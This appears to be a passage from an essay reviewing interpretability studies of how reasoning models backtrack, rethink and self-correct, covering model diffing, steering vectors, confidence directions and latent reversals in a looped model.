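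Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, isolated the change itself. They took a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, put back the MLP layers of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and trained a small addition $T_\ell$ in each layer to make up the difference:

$$\hat h_\ell = \hat h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}^{\text{base}}_\ell(\hat h'_\ell) + T_\ell(\hat h'_\ell)$$

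Each $T_\ell$ has 8,192 features, and very few are active at any token. Each feature in effect adds a row and a column to the MLP.

In one case, the model had correctly worked out that the answer to a competition problem was 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced which features contributed to that prediction. Features that promote words of hesitation contributed most. These depended partly on features that respond to the formatting of the prompt, and otherwise mostly on the base model's representations. The 70 contributed almost nothing, and none of the added features seemed to check the answer or represent doubt about it. Earlier occurrences of "wait" also contributed, as one would expect from an induction circuit.

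About 5,600 of the 229,000 added features were of these two kinds. Without them, "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per thousand tokens, and responses were less than half as long. Some of this drop was expected, because the researchers had selected most of these features for promoting such words. Accuracy didn't change on three of four tests, and on the hardest it fell from 26 to 20 percent. Much of this model's hesitation therefore seems to be a habit that doesn't make its answers more accurate.

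The model may still check its work, since the base model's layers might do the checking and the method tracks only what training changed in the MLPs. Hu and colleagues also note that an added feature may be a new computation, or training may have just slightly rotated or rescaled the output of an old one.

### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether a base model can reason if a reasoning model is used to select the kind of step to take. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, and trained a steering vector in the base model for each kind. Then they ran the two models side by side, with the base model writing the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, they used its activations to select one of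 the vectors and added that vector to the base model's activations.

They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this hybrid recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

These are some of the results on school mathematics problems:

| Base model | How the reasoning model learned | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
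| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 51.9% | 68.1% | 74.7% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation from R1 | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation from R1 | 45.6% | 44.0% | 94.3% | −3% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of 76 percent for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11 percent for distilled models, but this matches their results only if the average includes a model that had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled models average about 8 percent. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation changes the skills themselves.

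The last row of the table is the model pair that Ward and colleagues studied. An old direction triggers backtracking in the distilled model, but steering the base model recovers nothing. These results can both be true if distillation built a new mechanism that takes an old direction as input. However, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture what the distilled models do. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, by Hu and colleagues, cites a circuit analysis with a similar contrast. New attention heads appeared during distillation and other training on worked examples, while far fewer became active during reinforcement learning.

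The success with reinforcement learning is also slightly weaker evidence than the title suggests. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the hybrid can't be getting answers from the reasoning model, because steering affects only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens and uses few vectors. But 40 choices among 15 vectors can carry about 156 bits, and a school problem's answer needs perhaps ten, so the choices could in principle carry the answer. The vectors probably didn't encode answers this way, since they correspond to kinds of reasoning rather than numbers. Choosing the vectors at random still recovered 20 to 28 percent in the two pairs the researchers checked, compared with about 77 percent for the full method.

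The bigger difficulty is that knowing when to check may be most of the skill. A club player already knows how to analyze an exchange, but would win many more games if a grandmaster said when to look at one again. The reasoning model processes the whole solution as the base model generates it, so it may have detected an error before it triggers a check. These results support the fixed-base view's claim that the base model already had the component skills, but they don't show that it could have combined them by itself.

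### Confidence and the decision to stop

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines the points where a model has just proposed an answer and could stop. It uses about 9,400 traces from three 32-billion-parameter models (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and one distilled from R1) on mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests.

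Between 84 and 89 percent of the traces contained only one distinct answer. In those traces, the models proposed that answer about five to nine times on average. A word such as "wait" or "but" directly followed more than half of the proposals before the last. Most apparent backtracking at these points is therefore a model going over an answer it will keep. The count excludes changes the models made before first proposing an answer, so it doesn't show that they seldom correct intermediate steps.

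To find out what makes a model stop, Cheng and colleagues added a sentence after each proposal: "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They computed the expected value of the next digit and split the proposals at the median. They then applied the same difference-in-means formula to 100 high-confidence cases ($M^+$) and 100 low-confidence cases ($M^-$). For comparison, they computed a "commitment" direction from final and earlier proposals.

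They steered each model both ways along each direction. The table shows the difference between the two, first in the probability that a backtracking word comes next and then in stated confidence:

| Model | Backtracking, confidence direction | Backtracking, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 58.5 points | 55.6 points | 4.7 | 1.1 |
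| Qwen 3 32B | 64.5 points | 64.1 points | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.4 points | 81.4 points | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controls backtracking about as well as a direction built to control it, but the commitment direction hardly affects stated confidence. The confidence and commitment directions are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 in the layers that matter most.

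A likely explanation is that confidence is an input to the decision and commitment is close to its output. When Cheng and colleagues applied Olmo's output matrix to the confidence direction, the resulting words ranged from "flawless" at one end to "questionable" at the other. The commitment direction had "However" and "But" at one end and the beginning of the marker that closes the reasoning at the other. Intervening near the output can change the next word without changing whatever the model bases its confidence on.

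Models are usually more confident late in a trace, so the direction might have represented position in the trace rather than confidence. Cheng and colleagues recomputed the direction from cases matched for position, and the new version kept 89 percent of the original's effect on backtracking.

Steering also changed whole solutions. When the researchers raised confidence from an earlier proposal onward, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens and made 4.2 fewer further proposals on average. Lowering confidence added about 2,500 tokens and 4.8 proposals. Accuracy changed little either way. In one example, Olmo had proposed 107 and then wrote, "But since this is an Olympiad problem, maybe the answer is smaller." With its confidence raised, it wrote that it would go with 107, the correct answer.

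Raising confidence slightly from the start was riskier. It shortened responses by 8 to 20 percent but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. On the 2026 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8 to 75.8 percent, a loss of about six correct traces out of 120. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered much of the average accuracy loss but gave up at least half of the reduction in length. This suggests that some early uncertainty is useful, even if much of the later rechecking isn't.

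The experiment shows that confidence can control backtracking, but not how much it normally does. In the strongest single-token tests, the added vector was as long as the activation, which is a very large change. Without steering, Olmo and Qwen showed a moderate correlation (0.49 and 0.64) between a proposal's position along the direction and whether the model stopped, while the distilled model showed none. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which Olmo and Qwen had, might strengthen the link.

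This differs from the reflex that Hu and colleagues described, but the two are compatible. If a base model already represents confidence, the features that training adds could respond to that representation without performing a check. Nobody has tested this within a single model, and the two studies used models of very different sizes.

### Asking for a correction and pushing for one

Asking a model to revise its answer may also work by moving its activations along a direction that the model already has. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language in *Intrinsic Self-Correction in LLMs*. Six small models continued a sentence and were then asked four times, in the same words, to make the continuation respectful and non-toxic. Separately, the researchers computed a direction from 4,000 toxic and 4,000 non-toxic texts.

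Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round of revision. In that round, the activations in five of the six models shifted towards the non-toxic side. Later shifts had almost no consistent relation to the direction. When the researchers asked for more toxic text, the activations shifted towards the toxic side. Adding the vector without any request also mostly reduced toxicity, at least in the early and middle layers.

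Lee and colleagues conclude that this kind of steering causes self-correction. The alignment is weak evidence for that, because they measured the shift by subtracting the average activations over the old response from the average over the new one. If the new text is less toxic, its activations will lean towards the non-toxic side, however the model came to write it. The match was also closest in the middle and late layers, while adding the vector worked best in earlier ones. So the experiment shows that steering can produce a similar result, but not that the request works in the same way. The request also told the models exactly what to change, so they didn't have to find an error.

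Errors in reasoning are a harder test. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) gave two small models flawed solutions to mathematics problems, each followed by a single word. Words such as "Wait" led to many more corrections than words such as "Answer". The researchers computed the direction between the two groups in activation space and searched the vocabulary for other words that lay along it. For Gemma3-4B, the search found "Oops", which worked better than any of the three words they started with.

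Steering along the direction could suppress correction much more easily than it could produce it. Chang and colleagues see a security risk in this, since an attacker might stop a model from correcting itself. The asymmetry is unsurprising, because the model can skip the correction by just copying a number already in the text. To make the correction, it has to compute a new number, and no fixed vector can supply the right one for every problem.

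### Reversals without any words

All of these models think again by writing. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied one that can change its answer before it writes anything. The model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its activations through the same four layers many times for each token:

$$h_i = R(h_{i-1}), \qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(C(h_i))$$

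$R$ is the repeated block and $C$ is the final part of the network, which turns activations into a prediction. Huginn's developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so $p_i$ is the answer the model would give if it stopped after step $i$.

Cui and Ye gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each and read its answer at each of 30 steps. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three steps in a row, another later led for at least three, and the second option was the final answer. On a question about how to classify starfish, for example, the model first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm".

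Reversals occurred in 32 percent of cases. In 72 percent of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25 percent, but one in three is fairer, because the abandoned answers in their results are all wrong options and each question has three. The rate is still far above chance, which suggests that the model starts with a superficial match and that further passes through the same weights can overturn it.

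In 52 percent of the reversals, the model ended on the correct answer. Cui and Ye also report that accuracy was 34 percent higher with a reversal than without one, which would put accuracy without a reversal at about 39 percent. (Reading the 34 percent as percentage points would put it at 18 percent, which is worse than guessing.) They write that the model is more accurate "specifically because it revises", but the comparison can't establish that because the two groups contain different questions. The group without reversals includes questions on which the model chose a tempting wrong option and kept it, and nobody knows how it would have done on those if something had made it reconsider.

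A better comparison would use the same questions before and after the reversal, and Cui and Ye's readings already contain the data. Taken literally, their breakdown of abandoned answers implies that the model never gave up a correct one. If so, stopping it before each reversal would have lowered its overall accuracy by about 17 points ($0.32 \times 0.52$), which would be good evidence that the extra steps help. But nearly half of the model's reversals ended on a wrong answer, so it would be surprising if none of them had started from a right one.

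The researchers manipulated the answer options, but not whether the model reversed itself. When they replaced the correct option with a wrong one, the model never settled on an answer. It settled sooner when the wrong options were implausible than when they were plausible. The researchers report this difference in one place as a 54 percent reduction in steps, and in another as 54 percent more steps for the plausible options, which would be a reduction of only 35 percent.

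Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, had earlier found little sign of step-by-step reasoning in the same model. On problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, they tracked the intermediate result, 6, and the final one, 7, through 16 repetitions. Both rose together early on, with the 7 usually ahead, whereas in a model working in steps the 6 should have become likely first and the 7 later. In most examples the two changed places around the sixth repetition, but Lu and colleagues do not explain why.

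Lu and colleagues also found that what can be read from Huginn's activations depends heavily on where in the block they are taken and how they are decoded. This isn't a serious problem for Cui and Ye, because they read the activations at the end of the block through the model's own final layers, the combination that Lu and colleagues found meaningful. The limits on what the repetitions can do matter more. On school mathematics problems without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 3.1 percent with 4 repetitions to 4.9 percent with 32, and didn't improve with more. With written reasoning, accuracy was 24.9 percent by the stricter of two scoring methods.

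So a model can reverse itself without writing "wait", at least when it has to choose among four given options. This may be less unusual than the word "backtracking" suggests, because ordinary transformers can also favour one answer in their middle layers and another in their last ones, as the logit lens showed with "dog" and "cat". In Huginn, the activations at one position change while the weights and the question stay the same. This is further computation, and the results contain no sign that the model's concept of a fish changed.

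### Whether old parts count against revision

Several of these findings fit the fixed-base view, because the directions behind a reversal often existed before the behaviour appeared. But Ward, Venhoff, Hu and their colleagues all compared models with different weights, and in these studies training relied heavily on old directions. Since everyone in the dispute accepts that training can revise what a model has learned, reusing old directions doesn't rule out revision. To claim that it does is to overreach in the same way as Fodor's argument.

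Distillation seems to have attached a new response to a direction Llama already had, much as someone might connect an old smoke detector to a new sprinkler. The detector's signal stays the same, but it now triggers something the house couldn't do before. For revision within a context, the question is whether a prompt can also attach a new response to an existing direction.

Most of the experiments on confidence and toxicity don't bear on this, because the direction keeps its usual effect and the context only determines how far along it the activations lie. The closest example of a changed response is still the conversation about chakras, after which the same steering made Gemma answer "No" instead of "Yes".

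Researchers could test this directly with Ward and colleagues' pair of models by putting several of the distilled model's traces into the base model's prompt, giving it a new problem, and steering it along the old direction. The traces alone might make it write "wait" more often, since it could copy the word, so researchers would also need to run the same prompt without steering and with a random vector of the same length. If the old direction now triggered backtracking, the prompt would have produced an effect that otherwise required distillation.

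A defender of the fixed-base view could still reply that the base model had learned this response from its training text and that the prompt only elicited it. To test this, the researchers could edit the traces so that an arbitrary word, such as "marble", follows every doubtful step. Ordinary text doesn't link doubt with marble, so if steering along the direction then made the base model write "marble", the prompt would have given an existing direction a role that it didn't get from training, even though the model already had the mechanism for linking the direction to the word.
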